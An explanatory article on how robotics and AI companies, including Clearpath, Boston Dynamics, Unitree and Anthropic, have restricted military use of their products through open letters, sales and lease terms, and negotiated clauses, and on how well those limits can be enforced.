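# Pledges and contract clauses by robotics and AI companies against military use of their products

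## What do the pledges and clauses forbid?

Since 2014, companies that make robots and artificial intelligence (AI) systems have set limits on military use of their products in open letters, website policies, sales contracts and talks with governments. Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian maker of self-driving vehicles that then had 56 employees, declared its opposition to "killer robots" in August 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) that it believed no company had made such a declaration before. In October 2022 six robot makers, including Clearpath, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots, meaning mobile machines that suit many civilian and government tasks. Boston Dynamics, another of the six, also forbids weapons in the sales terms for its four-legged robot Spot.

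The best-known case is that of Anthropic, the developer of the language model Claude. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for two purposes, and it later sued over the penalties that followed. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

None of these companies ruled out military customers altogether. Clearpath wrote in the same letter that it would continue to supply armies, and US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The companies' prohibitions are narrower and differ a good deal from one text to the next.

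### Who makes the promise, and what follows if someone breaks it

An open letter binds only the people who sign it, and only through their reputation. Clearpath's letter is mostly an argument for an international ban. In a statement the Campaign quoted alongside it, the company vowed not to manufacture armed robots "that remove humans from the loop". Customers signed nothing, so an army that mounts a gun on a Clearpath vehicle breaks no promise of its own. *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022), an open letter carried by Business Wire, goes further. In it, six robot makers pledged not to weaponise their robots or support others in doing so, and to review customers' plans "when possible". The letter contains no complaints procedure or penalty.

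A company policy is a set of published rules that the company can rewrite at any time. It binds customers only when a contract refers to it, as happened with Anthropic's usage policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses. The Pentagon accessed Claude through other firms' platforms, and those firms agreed to a version of the policy with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers get. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), that version allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

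Standard terms of sale bind the customer, who accepts them by ordering. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) reject any conflicting wording on the buyer's purchase order. A buyer who uses Spot as a weapon loses the warranty and the contract's protection against claims for indirect damages. The software licence also ends automatically, and Boston Dynamics may disable the robot. The terms also give customers a contractual duty to follow the ethical principles on the company's website.

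The company and the government bargain over the wording of a negotiated clause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a Pentagon under secretary, Emil Michael, traded drafts between December 2025 and March 2026. The Pentagon wanted an "any lawful use" term, which would let it use Claude for any purpose the law allows. In principle, a customer that breaks a negotiated clause is in breach of contract, but violations are harder to detect. The court described Anthropic's existing restriction as "a purely contractual limit": the company cannot enforce it by technical means and cannot directly see what the Pentagon does with the model.

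### The older practice: end-use assurances

States set conditions on the use of weapons long before robotics and AI companies did. A government that sells arms abroad commonly asks the buyer for an end-use assurance, a promise to use the arms only for agreed purposes and not to pass them on without the seller's consent. If the buyer breaks the promise, the selling state can withhold spare parts or refuse the next order. Even so, its control is limited. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to US policy on autonomous weapons partly because the United States would lose exclusive control over any it sold abroad. A company that limits its own government is in a weaker position still, because the government writes the laws under which the company operates, can buy from a rival, and may be able to compel supply. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production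 Act to compel Anthropic. The government can also make rules against the limit itself. In June 2026 the White House, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), told national security agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which US forces depend. Boston Dynamics' right to switch off a misused Spot seems to conflict with that, at least if a unit relies on the robot in its missions. States and companies also differ in legitimacy. An arms-exporting state imposes its conditions as foreign policy, for which it answers to its own public, while a company answers to its owners. Whether that should disqualify a company from setting limits is a large part of the later argument.

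### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Clearpath's letter and one of Anthropic's limits depend on whether a weapon is autonomous. The usual American definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". To engage a target is to attack it. A weapon that picks its own targets counts as autonomous even when an operator watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or particular groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may still find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) matches these categories to phrases common in the debate. A human is "in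 the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one, and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade without agreeing on a treaty to govern them. At the March 2026 session, they still disagreed sharply over binding language on human control, as the Lieber Institute reported in *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

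The US directive requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this judgement can lie in the decision to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself, so a person need not approve every attack. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive's text contradicts this, since much of it is a procedure for approving weapons that have no such operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

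The directive requires testing and high-level approval. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces field it. The deputy secretary can waive the approval requirement in cases of urgent military need. Some supervised weapons are exempt from it, chiefly those that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack, but only if they fire at objects and not at people.

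This version dates from January 2023. The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published one. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, but not to tell the public or get Congress's permission. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the human-judgement standard into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Until such a law passes, a vendor that accepts "any lawful use" is relying partly on a policy that the Pentagon, its customer, can rewrite.

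### Four uses of a bought product

Suppose an army buys a product and uses it in one of four ways:

- (a) a robot patrols with cameras;
- (b) a robot carries a rifle that a soldier fires remotely;
- (c) software selects people and fires on them by itself;
- (d) an AI model ranks targets for a human to approve.

The table applies each text to its own company's product: a Clearpath vehicle, a robot from one of the six makers, a Spot, or a system that runs on Claude. The two letters put no duty on the army, so for them "forbids" means that the company would break its word by building a product for that use or supporting the use. A question mark means that the wording leaves real doubt.

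| Use | Clearpath's letter, 2014 | Robot makers' letter, 2022 | Spot terms, 2025 | Anthropic's two limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Camera patrol | Allows | Allows | Allows (?) unless the aim is to intimidate | Allows (?) unless it amounts to mass surveillance of Americans |
| (b) Rifle, soldier fires | Allows | Forbids (?) given the exception for states | Forbids | Allows |
| (c) Software selects and fires | Forbids | Forbids (?) given the same exception | Forbids | Forbids |
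| (d) AI ranks, human approves | Allows (?) if the approval is a real decision | Allows | (?) if Spot's images feed the ranking | Allows (?) if the approval is a real decision |

The texts differ most clearly on the rifle in case (b). Clearpath's 2014 letter defined a killer robot as a system in which "a human does not make the final decision" to take potentially lethal action. A soldier with a trigger makes that decision, so the letter does not forbid the rifle. The 2022 letter forbids the gun itself and expressly covers robots under remote control. Clearpath signed both letters, so its promise had grown considerably in eight years. The later letter is narrower in another respect, because it covers general-purpose robots and the software behind them, while Clearpath in 2014 opposed lethal autonomy in any machine, including one designed as a weapon from the start.

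The doubt over the 2022 letter comes from one sentence near its end. The six companies that signed it say they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. The more natural reading is that the companies did not want to condemn weapons already in service, and that the sentence does not permit anyone to arm their robots. But the letter does not define "existing", and an army could argue that remotely fired guns are an existing technology. Because no contract backs the letter, a court is unlikely to define the word.

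Boston Dynamics' terms have no exception for states. They forbid customers to use Spot as a weapon, to "enable any weapon" with it, or to intentionally harm or intimidate people or animals with it. That settles (b) and (c), and it also rules out some uses that don't involve a weapon. The terms allow an ordinary patrol around a depot but not one that an army sends through a village to frighten residents, and much of what soldiers do at checkpoints falls somewhere between the two. The terms don't define "enable", which is even harder to apply. If a Spot scouts a building and its pictures help a mortar crew choose where to fire, the robot has arguably enabled a weapon without carrying one.

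Anthropic's two limits depend on the purpose, not the machine. They allow Claude to help a soldier aim a rifle or to sort footage from a camera patrol abroad. The same sorting work on American streets could become mass surveillance, and the court's summary gives no threshold for "mass". Case (c) is clear if nobody supervises the weapon, but less clear if an operator watches and can abort. The Pentagon's definition still counts that weapon as autonomous, but Amodei's stated objection was to "fully autonomous weapons", a phrase many people reserve for systems with no supervisor.

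A weapon's hardware also doesn't determine whether a pledge forbids it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the defence company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone, though an operator reportedly makes the decision to attack. That practice probably complies with a limit on use, such as Anthropic's. But Clearpath promised not to *manufacture* robots that remove the human from the decision, and a machine that needs only a change of orders to do so would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

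Case (d) matters most at present because armies already work this way. Under the directive, a weapon that ranks targets stays semi-autonomous if an operator decides which ones to attack. By the same logic, Clearpath's letter and Anthropic's limits allow case (d). How much control the operator has then depends on how that decision is made. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not amount to control when AI shortens the time to intervene, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. According to NOTUS, Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each attack, since many officers may have worked in parallel. But neither Clearpath's definition nor the court's account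 of Anthropic's limits sets a minimum time or amount of information for an approval to count as a decision.

The directive may not help much either, because it governs weapon systems, and a language model that draws up a target list at headquarters is arguably not part of one. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, linked this proposal to lawmakers' concern about AI-generated target lists.

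## How did robot makers come to pledge not to arm their machines?

The first pledges came out of a campaign against weapons that choose their own targets. Robot makers took up the simpler question of whether their products should carry guns years later, after other people had begun mounting guns on them.

### Clearpath's letter of 2014

Ryan Gariepy, Clearpath's co-founder and chief technical officer, drafted the company's letter of 13 August 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted governments to ban fully autonomous weapons in advance, was then sixteen months old. In a 2015 interview with Morley for *Getting to Know Ryan Gariepy*, he traced his interest to a Human Rights Watch report, *Losing Humanity*, and to earlier books by Peter W. Singer and Ron Arkin on robots in war. He also thought private industry was overtaking the military as the main force in robotics research.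 If so, the weapons might exist before governments agreed on rules for them.

Gariepy objected only to machines that could kill without a human making the final decision, not to military robots or autonomy in general. He conceded that a computer might make fewer rash decisions under fire than a soldier under stress. But he argued that a robot would not refuse an inhumane order, and that for the foreseeable future computers could not judge whether a target was legitimate or an attack proportionate. Better software could eventually answer the objection about judging targets, but the one about orders is harder to resolve because an army is unlikely to buy a weapon that might refuse them.

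He also raised engineering concerns at a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in April 2015. He said that robot designers trade capability against predictability, and that he expected military pressure to favour capability. The New Atlantis (2015), a journal that covered the meeting, reported his example of image-recognition software that outperforms people but can still fail on a picture after someone adds noise too faint for a human to notice.

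None of this gave Clearpath a reason to drop its military customers, which included Canada's Department of National Defence and the research arms of the US Navy, Army and Air Force. Gariepy told Morley that unmanned systems keep service members out of harm's way. He objected only to one kind of decision. In the letter, the company offered armies more autonomous systems, "especially" for logistics, reconnaissance, and search and rescue, but did not limit the offer to those uses.

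Over beers in Geneva, the New Atlantis writer asked Gariepy what weapons work he would refuse. Gariepy said he would not write navigation software for a client's autonomous tank, even if Clearpath's only job was to keep the tank from running people over. That goes further than the company's vow not to *manufacture* such machines. He declined to answer when asked about a drone that patrols an estate with a taser and a missile that uses a Clearpath algorithm to steer away from people. He said he had a business to run, and that as a private entrepreneur he could decide each case as it arose, or change his mind. He wanted a law partly so that he wouldn't have to think about such cases.

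Gariepy wrote that Clearpath had "more to lose than others might" by speaking out, and he told Morley he expected to lose some military contracts eventually. He didn't name any that the company had lost. Clearpath did not make the product it had pledged to give up, and it kept its existing customers. Gariepy also reported that engineers applying for jobs brought up the issue and that the public was more supportive than he had expected. The New Atlantis doubted that the company had risked more than it gained in free publicity. Clearpath had 56 employees when it published the letter and about 100 a year later. It was a young firm in a growing field, so the pledge may have had little to do with that growth, but it evidently did no serious damage.

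### Cyberdyne's shares

A promise like Clearpath's lasts only as long as the company's managers and their successors want to keep it. Cyberdyne, a Japanese maker of robotic exoskeletons that listed in Tokyo in March 2014, says its share structure is meant to keep its technology in peaceful use and prevent anyone from using it to harm people or create military weapons. According to its *Stock Information*, an ordinary shareholder needs 100 shares for one vote, while a holder of Class B shares needs only ten. The founder, Yoshiyuki Sankai, and two foundations he runs hold the Class B shares, which make up about 36% of all shares and carry about 85% of the votes.

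The arrangement protects the policy against investors, because a defence company could buy every ordinary share and still be outvoted on every decision. But it doesn't bind Sankai himself or a customer who already owns an exoskeleton. It also gives Sankai control over everything else the company does, which many founders want for reasons unrelated to weapons.

### Letters to governments, and one promise

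The collective letters of the next few years were much larger than Clearpath's effort, and at first the signatories asked more of governments than of themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, hosted all the letters, and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, helped to organise them.

AI researchers released the first open letter in July 2015 at a conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". It excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because humans make all the targeting decisions for those. The signatories mainly feared an arms race. They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, so every major army could mass-produce them cheaply, and terrorists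 and dictators would soon find them on the black market. Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) counted 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people among the signatories by January 2016. By May 2026, 34,378 people had signed.

The researchers wrote that most of their colleagues had no interest in building AI weapons, but this statement did not commit anyone to refusing such work. They also worried that those who did build AI weapons would tarnish the field and set off a public backlash against AI. The robot makers made much the same argument about their own products in 2022.

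Walsh then wanted to show that industry shared the researchers' concern. In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries signed a letter to the states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Gariepy signed first, as Clearpath Robotics (2017) announced. Other signatories included Elon Musk, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Brian Gerkey, whose organisation, now called Open Robotics, later helped write the 2022 letter.

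The timing was awkward because the UN had just cancelled the first meeting of its expert group on autonomous weapons after a few states failed to pay their contributions. In *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that the talks had stalled over a shortfall of a few hundred thousand dollars. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders offered technical advice and begged the states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". They did not explicitly ask for a ban, but the organisers did in the press release, a difference that Morris (2017) noticed in Fortune. The founders also did not say what their own companies would refuse to build.

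Gariepy acknowledged that a ban would be hard to police. He told IEEE Spectrum that he knew of no technical feature an outsider could easily audit that turns a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one. He preferred reliable records of who had looked at a situation and authorised the machine to act. Mary-Anne Williams, an Australian roboticist who had signed the 2015 letter, said in the same article that a ban might stop countries such as Australia from developing defensive systems and leave them exposed to opponents who ignored it.

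The third text, which its organisers announced in Stockholm in July 2018, did commit its signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) again called for international law, but in its absence the signatories promised neither to take part in nor to support developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. This promise is broader than Clearpath's 2014 vow, which covered only manufacture. A firm that knowingly sold navigation software for Gariepy's hypothetical tank would probably break the 2018 pledge.

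More than 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries had signed the pledge by the day of its launch, along with 2,400 individuals from 90 countries, according to *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). The signatories included Clearpath and Google DeepMind, whose parent company had published its own AI principles a month earlier. Conn explained that the pledge did not cover existing drones under human control, or systems that only defend against other weapons. These exemptions appear in the announcement but not in the pledge, so a signatory who wanted to build an automatic missile interceptor would have to rely on the word "lethal" in the pledge to argue that it was allowed.

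Anyone could sign the pledge by entering a name in a web form, and the organisers appointed nobody to check what signatories did afterwards. It had 5,218 signatures by April 2026, less than a sixth of the number on the 2015 letter. The two were publicised differently, so the gap is a poor measure of reluctance to pledge, but it is consistent with the suspicion that people are more willing to ask governments for a ban than to restrict themselves.

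### Armed robot dogs

None of these letters dealt with robot-mounted guns that a person fires by remote control. In October 2021 Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company, displayed a four-legged robot with such a gun at the annual conference of the Association of the United States Army. The gun, a rifle made by SWORD International, had a claimed range of about 1,200 metres. The company told Popular Science that a person had to operate both the robot and the weapon (*Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog*, 2021). On its own, the robot could only avoid obstacles and follow a set route. It was not a killer robot by Gariepy's definition, and a signatory of the 2018 pledge could have built it without breaking the pledge.

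Amateurs were doing similar things with robots they had bought. In July 2022 a video showed a gun firing from the back of a robot dog made by Unitree, a Chinese company. A Russian hoverbike maker had reportedly armed the robot (Military Times, *Robotics companies don't want robots weaponized. Will anyone listen*, 2022). Some videos that year explained how to attach the weapon (Crowe, *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots*, 2022). Spot also appeared in videos of unauthorised modifications (Contreras, *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots*, 2022).

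This subject was especially awkward for Boston Dynamics because the Pentagon had paid for much of its early work. According to the NZ Herald, the company won about $140 million in Pentagon contracts between 2000 and its sale to Google in 2013. One of these contracts, worth $32 million, came from the US Marine Corps and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Scientific American reported that it paid for a four-legged robot that would carry troops' supplies. The military eventually gave up on the pack robots because they were too noisy.

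Boston Dynamics' military funding had already fallen under Google. The company received $31.2 million from DARPA, the Army and the Navy in 2013, but only one payment, of $1.1 million, in the part of 2014 that TechCentral.ie (2014) examined. The site took this as a sign that Google was reluctant to pursue military projects, though it could not establish the reason. Google later sold the company to SoftBank, and Hyundai bought a majority stake in June 2021. By then Boston Dynamics was selling Spot mainly to industrial customers.

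Police forces also bought or leased some Spots, which brought the company its worst publicity. The New York Police Department cancelled a $94,000 lease in 2021 after a public outcry over privacy and aggressive policing (Ventresca, 2022, *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*). Since even an unarmed Spot had caused such an outcry, videos of armed ones were an obvious commercial threat. Robert Playter, the company's chief executive, made much the same point to Axios in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), saying that society would accept the technology broadly only if the public knew it could trust it.

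### The letter of October 2022

Boston Dynamics led the effort with five partners: Clearpath; Unitree; Agility Robotics, an American maker of two-legged robots; ANYbotics, a Swiss company; and Open Robotics, which develops free robot software. Open Robotics said the companies talked for about a year before publishing the pledge, so the talks began around the time Ghost Robotics showed its rifle. The companies blamed "a small number of people" who had publicised makeshift weapons on commercial robots, and did not mention Ghost Robotics.

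The signatories' central commitment was not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or software, or support others who do, but its practical effect varied between them. Boston Dynamics had little to change, since its sales terms had banned weapons from the start, and it could act against customers who broke them. Open Robotics could do far less because it gives away ROS, a widely used set of tools for programming robots, under licences so permissive that it considered limiting weapons use "difficult, if not impossible". It could still promise to withhold its own expertise and labour from anyone building an armed robot.

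The companies also pledged to review customers' intended uses "when possible", a phrase that Military Times singled out as a reason for scepticism. A maker can question a police department before a sale, but it has less chance to question someone who buys a robot second-hand. Boston Dynamics' *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* describes asking prospective buyers about their plans and staying in touch after the sale. By late 2023 the company was also requiring US police customers to write a policy on how they would use the robot and to share that policy with their communities, though it left the content largely to the police.

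The signatories also promised to explore technical features that might prevent misuse. Fourteen months after the letter, in December 2023, Playter described experiments and open questions to a US Senate forum, but no working safeguard. His *Written Statement of Robert Playter* (2023) says that Boston Dynamics had experimented with ways for a robot to detect that someone had armed it, and had found this "a complex, substantial undertaking". He suggested that the government fund research or offer a prize. An emergency stop button is a simpler idea but also has problems. A robot that loses power on a staircase may fall on someone. A suspect could disable a police robot if anyone could press the button, and restricting its use would require somebody to choose who can press it and keep everyone else out.

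The letter ends by asking policymakers to prohibit misuse and others in robotics to make similar pledges. A Boston Dynamics spokesperson told Contreras that the companies hoped their "strength in numbers" would get policymakers to engage. Playter later told the senators that Boston Dynamics was working with lawmakers in Massachusetts and other states on bills against making, selling or using robots with mounted weapons. The bills exempted military systems, defence contractors and bomb squads, which helps to explain the letter's exception for governments' "existing technologies". Playter described the goal as a ban on weaponised robots "in civilian society".

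Ventresca took the exception to mean that the companies accepted weaponised robots so long as private citizens and firms did not have them. That is about right for the law Boston Dynamics wanted, but it overstates the pledge, since the companies nowhere agreed that governments could arm *their* robots. In its published ethical principles, Boston Dynamics welcomes government customers but refuses to work with anyone who wants to use its robots for autonomous targeting. Still, the word "existing" in the exception could cover a lot. Military Times recalled that Israeli agents had killed an Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020 with a machine gun in a parked vehicle, fired by an operator more than a thousand miles away.

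The Daily Beast's *Boston Dynamics and Other Tech Companies Swear Not to Weaponize Their Robots* also objected that the companies had not defined weaponisation. It argued that a robot dog without a gun could still serve as a weapon if police used it to enforce harmful practices against marginalised groups. That is a very broad use of the word, and Boston Dynamics addresses part of the concern separately by forbidding customers to intimidate people or violate civil rights laws.

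A more concrete objection concerned Boston Dynamics' owner, Hyundai. In Stop Killer Robots' *Robotics industry takes a stand*, Catherine Connolly pointed out that another Hyundai subsidiary, Hyundai Rotem, was developing a walking robot with weapons for counter-terrorism. A company press release had described a second Rotem military robot, with legs and wheels, as "based on Spot". The phrase might mean that the robots shared technology or only that their designs were similar. If Boston Dynamics had helped to build an armed version, that would be hard to reconcile with its promise not to support others in arming robots. But Hyundai and Rotem had not signed the pledge, and Boston Dynamics has no equivalent of Sankai's voting shares to stop an owner from selling weapons.

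### Ghost Robotics' answer

Ghost Robotics did not sign the pledge. Its chief executive, Jiren Parikh, had already told the news site TechCrunch that because the company sold to the military, it didn't know what its customers did with the robots, and that it was "not going to dictate to our government customers". He did limit who could buy the robots, saying the company would sell only to the United States and allied governments.

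Parikh died in March 2022, seven months before the letter, so his remarks were not a reply to it. The company kept its policy after his death. In May, his co-founder Gavin Kenneally repeated that it sold only to allied buyers, and the company reported on its website that it had shipped more than 200 robots to over 25 national security customers, according to The Washington Times (2022). Some of its robots patrolled air bases and the Mexican border without weapons.

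Ghost Robotics later applauded the spirit of the pledge in *Robots in the Real World*, but objected that the signatories had never defined "general purpose". The criticism is fair, because a maker could sell an armed model of the same robot and call it a special-purpose machine. The letter's reasoning also rests on robots being "widely available to the public", which hardly describes a robot sold mostly to armies, so Ghost Robotics might have been able to sign without giving up its rifle.

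Ghost Robotics argued more broadly that in a democracy the elected government should set such policy, and that the United States already does so through export controls and Directive 3000.09. The six signatories also wanted legislation, so the disagreement is mainly about what a seller should do until it passes. The directive offers little help with that, because it regulates how much a weapon may do by itself and has no rule against a soldier firing a rifle from a robot dog, the use that set off the argument. Ghost Robotics made a stronger point when it noted that videos had since emerged of the Chinese army testing armed robots made by Unitree, one of the six signatories.

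## Have the robot makers' pledges kept weapons off their robots?

The videos of armed Unitree robots do not prove that Unitree broke its pledge. In 2022, Unitree and five other makers promised not to arm their robots or support others in doing so. An army can buy a robot through a dealer and add a gun without the maker's support, so a company can keep its pledge while its robots carry weapons. Whether the pledge helps keep weapons off the robots depends on how the maker chooses its customers and what it can still do after delivery.

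### Choosing the buyers

In early 2021, after an art project embarrassed it, Boston Dynamics described how it screens buyers. According to Vice, the company checks purchase requests against the US government's denied persons list, which names people and firms that may not receive American exports. Michael Perry of Boston Dynamics told Digital Trends that the company often turned down a sale if the buyer's plans violated its terms. A few months earlier, he had refused a "pretty lucrative" order from a haunted house that wanted to use Spot to scare visitors, because the terms forbid intimidation.

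The haunted house had told Boston Dynamics what it wanted. Someone who planned to arm a Spot would have good reason to describe a different use, and the denied persons list catches only buyers the government has already barred. Screening therefore mostly stops honest customers with unsuitable plans. It is of some use with police departments and large companies, which can't easily hide what they do with a robot, but much less with an individual who could arm one in a workshop.

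### What the Spot terms let the maker do

The penalties in the Boston Dynamics sale terms for using Spot as a weapon vary greatly in severity. The mildest is losing the warranty, which lasts only twelve months unless the customer buys a service plan. Any unauthorised modification voids it anyway. Boston Dynamics can also refuse to ship further orders, which matters to a customer with a fleet but hardly to one with a single robot. If somebody is hurt and sues Boston Dynamics, the customer who armed the robot must generally defend the company and pay its costs, but this protects the company only if the customer has the money.

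The serious penalty is losing the software licence, after which Boston Dynamics may "disable some or all Product functionality". Spot has to balance constantly to stay upright, so it is nearly useless without its software. But the terms don't specify how Boston Dynamics would disable a robot, and the company presumably couldn't disable one that an army kept off every outside network.

Under these terms, Boston Dynamics cannot take back a Spot it has sold, because ownership passes to the customer on delivery. A customer who leases a Spot does not own it. Boston Dynamics' *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2025) requires the customer to "ensure that the Product is not used" as a weapon, so the customer is also responsible for what other people do with the robot. The customer may not sublet the robot without written consent. If the customer breaks the weapons rule, Boston Dynamics can cancel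 the lease, demand the rent for the whole term, claim the robot's replacement value and "repossess the Product wherever found, with or without legal process". It may also act on credible information that a customer intends to break an important term.

The lease gives the maker more control than a sale does, but most of the lease's remedies require ten days' written notice, while the licence for a sold robot ends immediately.

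Boston Dynamics still has to find out about a violation. The lease lets it inspect the robot, but again only with ten days' notice, which gives the customer enough time to remove a gun. In the sale terms, the customer does not agree to any inspection. Boston Dynamics may use the data Spot records about its own performance to handle support requests and improve its products, but policing customers is not a listed purpose. The company probably learns of most violations from videos that people post publicly.

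Resale makes detection harder, but the maker keeps some rights. Boston Dynamics' software licence is non-transferable, so a second-hand buyer may own the robot without automatically having the right to run it. The company could object to that buyer having an armed robot even if the buyer had never signed anything, but it would first have to identify the buyer.

### The paintball robot

For the art project "Spot's Rampage", MSCHF, a group of artists in New York, tested these rules in public by fitting a Spot with a paintball gun and putting it in a gallery. The Art Newspaper reported before the event that members of the public could take turns controlling the robot from their phones and firing the gun. The group wanted to draw attention to what a military could do with such a robot.

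Boston Dynamics condemned "the portrayal of our technology in any way that promotes violence, harm or intimidation". The word "portrayal" would cover a film as well as an actual gun, and it fits the worry about public trust that later led to the 2022 letter. The penalty the company mentioned was losing the warranty on a $74,500 robot.

Whether MSCHF broke the rule on weapons is debatable. A paintball gun can injure someone at close range, but this one was firing at artworks in a closed room. Boston Dynamics' current wording does not define a weapon, so a court would have to decide whether the gun's design or the artists' use of it made it one. Perry's remarks imply that the company had warned MSCHF as it warned other customers, so it had not lost track of the robot through a chain of resales. Boston Dynamics knew who had the robot and what they planned, and it objected loudly, but the event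 went ahead.

It ended with Spot failing to function correctly, according to The Conversation. A robot that strangers are steering around a gallery can fail for many reasons, so the failure is not evidence that Boston Dynamics had switched it off.

### Police robots

The New York Police Department's lease ended early for a different reason. Gizmodo's *Boston Dynamics Promises Not to Make a Robocop* linked the cancellation to videos of the robot entering a public housing project. Residents, not the manufacturer, forced the police to give up the robot. This suggests that a city's voters can get a robot withdrawn faster than a contract can, but it doesn't show whether the weapons ban works, because the robot had no gun.

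Gizmodo also questioned how Boston Dynamics' rule applies when a robot contributes to harm indirectly. Massachusetts police had tested a Spot that could open doors. Gizmodo asked whether a department would be using the robot to harm someone if Spot opened a door and officers then shot an innocent man inside. It also raised the case of a Spot carrying ammunition to an infantryman. Boston Dynamics did not directly say whether such police uses would break its principles. It gave bomb inspection, gas detection and search and rescue as proper uses. When asked about a robot stamping someone to death, it replied that its terms prohibit harming people.

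The harder questions stayed open. Under the current wording, the ammunition would probably count as enabling a weapon, since a rifle is useless without it. The door is more doubtful, because the terms require *intentional* use to harm or intimidate, and officers who send a robot ahead usually want to avoid a shooting.

Under the December 2025 terms, Boston Dynamics requires American police customers to have a use policy, which should cover weaponisation, privacy, surveillance and civil rights. Departments must publish the policy's provisions before their first robot arrives. The policy can't permit a gun, because the weapons ban still applies, but it gives residents published rules to hold the department to. Gizmodo would have preferred the makers to refuse all police and military customers. That would have ruled out the door and ammunition cases, but also the bomb inspections, and it would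 not have affected private owners.

### Unitree

The Russian video of an armed Unitree robot appeared three months before Unitree signed the letter, so the company had not yet promised anything. Military Times identified Alexander Atamanov, the hoverbike manufacturer, as the man who had reportedly equipped the robot. It did not report whether Unitree took any action against him or how he got the robot, so it is unclear whether better screening would have stopped him.

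The Chinese army's tests are a harder case for Unitree because they came to light after it had signed the pledge. If the army bought ordinary robots on the open market, Unitree kept its narrow promise not to arm its products and may have broken only the looser promise to review customers' plans "when possible". If Unitree supplied the robots knowing what they were for, or helped to adapt them, it broke the pledge outright. The videos alone don't show which happened. A Chinese company would also find it hard to refuse its own army, even if it had signed a pledge abroad.

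Unitree's promise matters more than most of the others because of the company's place in the market. Chan (2026) reported in *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* that China has roughly 85% of the world market for humanoid robots. Unitree is one of China's two leading makers. Manufacturers shipped only about 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, but Chinese firms are cutting costs faster than most of their foreign competitors. Asking every buyer what the robot is for becomes harder as a company sells more robots and earns less on each.

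### Humanoid makers that want military work

Tesla, which had just shown a prototype of its humanoid, Optimus, did not sign the six companies' letter (Fortune, 2022). The humanoid business has grown much larger since, and newer firms have taken opposite positions on defence.

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, is said to refuse military work. The best-known statement of this comes from Sankaet Pathak, the chief executive of its competitor Foundation Future Industries, who said in an interview that Figure "has sworn off doing anything in defense". Sacra's *Foundation's Dual-Use Humanoid Strategy*, a profile of Foundation based on that interview, also treats this as Figure's deliberate policy. But Pathak had an interest in contrasting the two companies, because the contrast leaves the defence market to his, and his statement does not bind Figure.

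Foundation, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024, has openly pursued that market. In early 2026 it sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine and tested them there with Ukrainian officials and US government backing. The Next Web reported that the company had $24 million in Pentagon contracts and called the trip the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre. Its chief strategy adviser is Eric Trump, the president's son, a connection Senator Elizabeth Warren has called "corruption".

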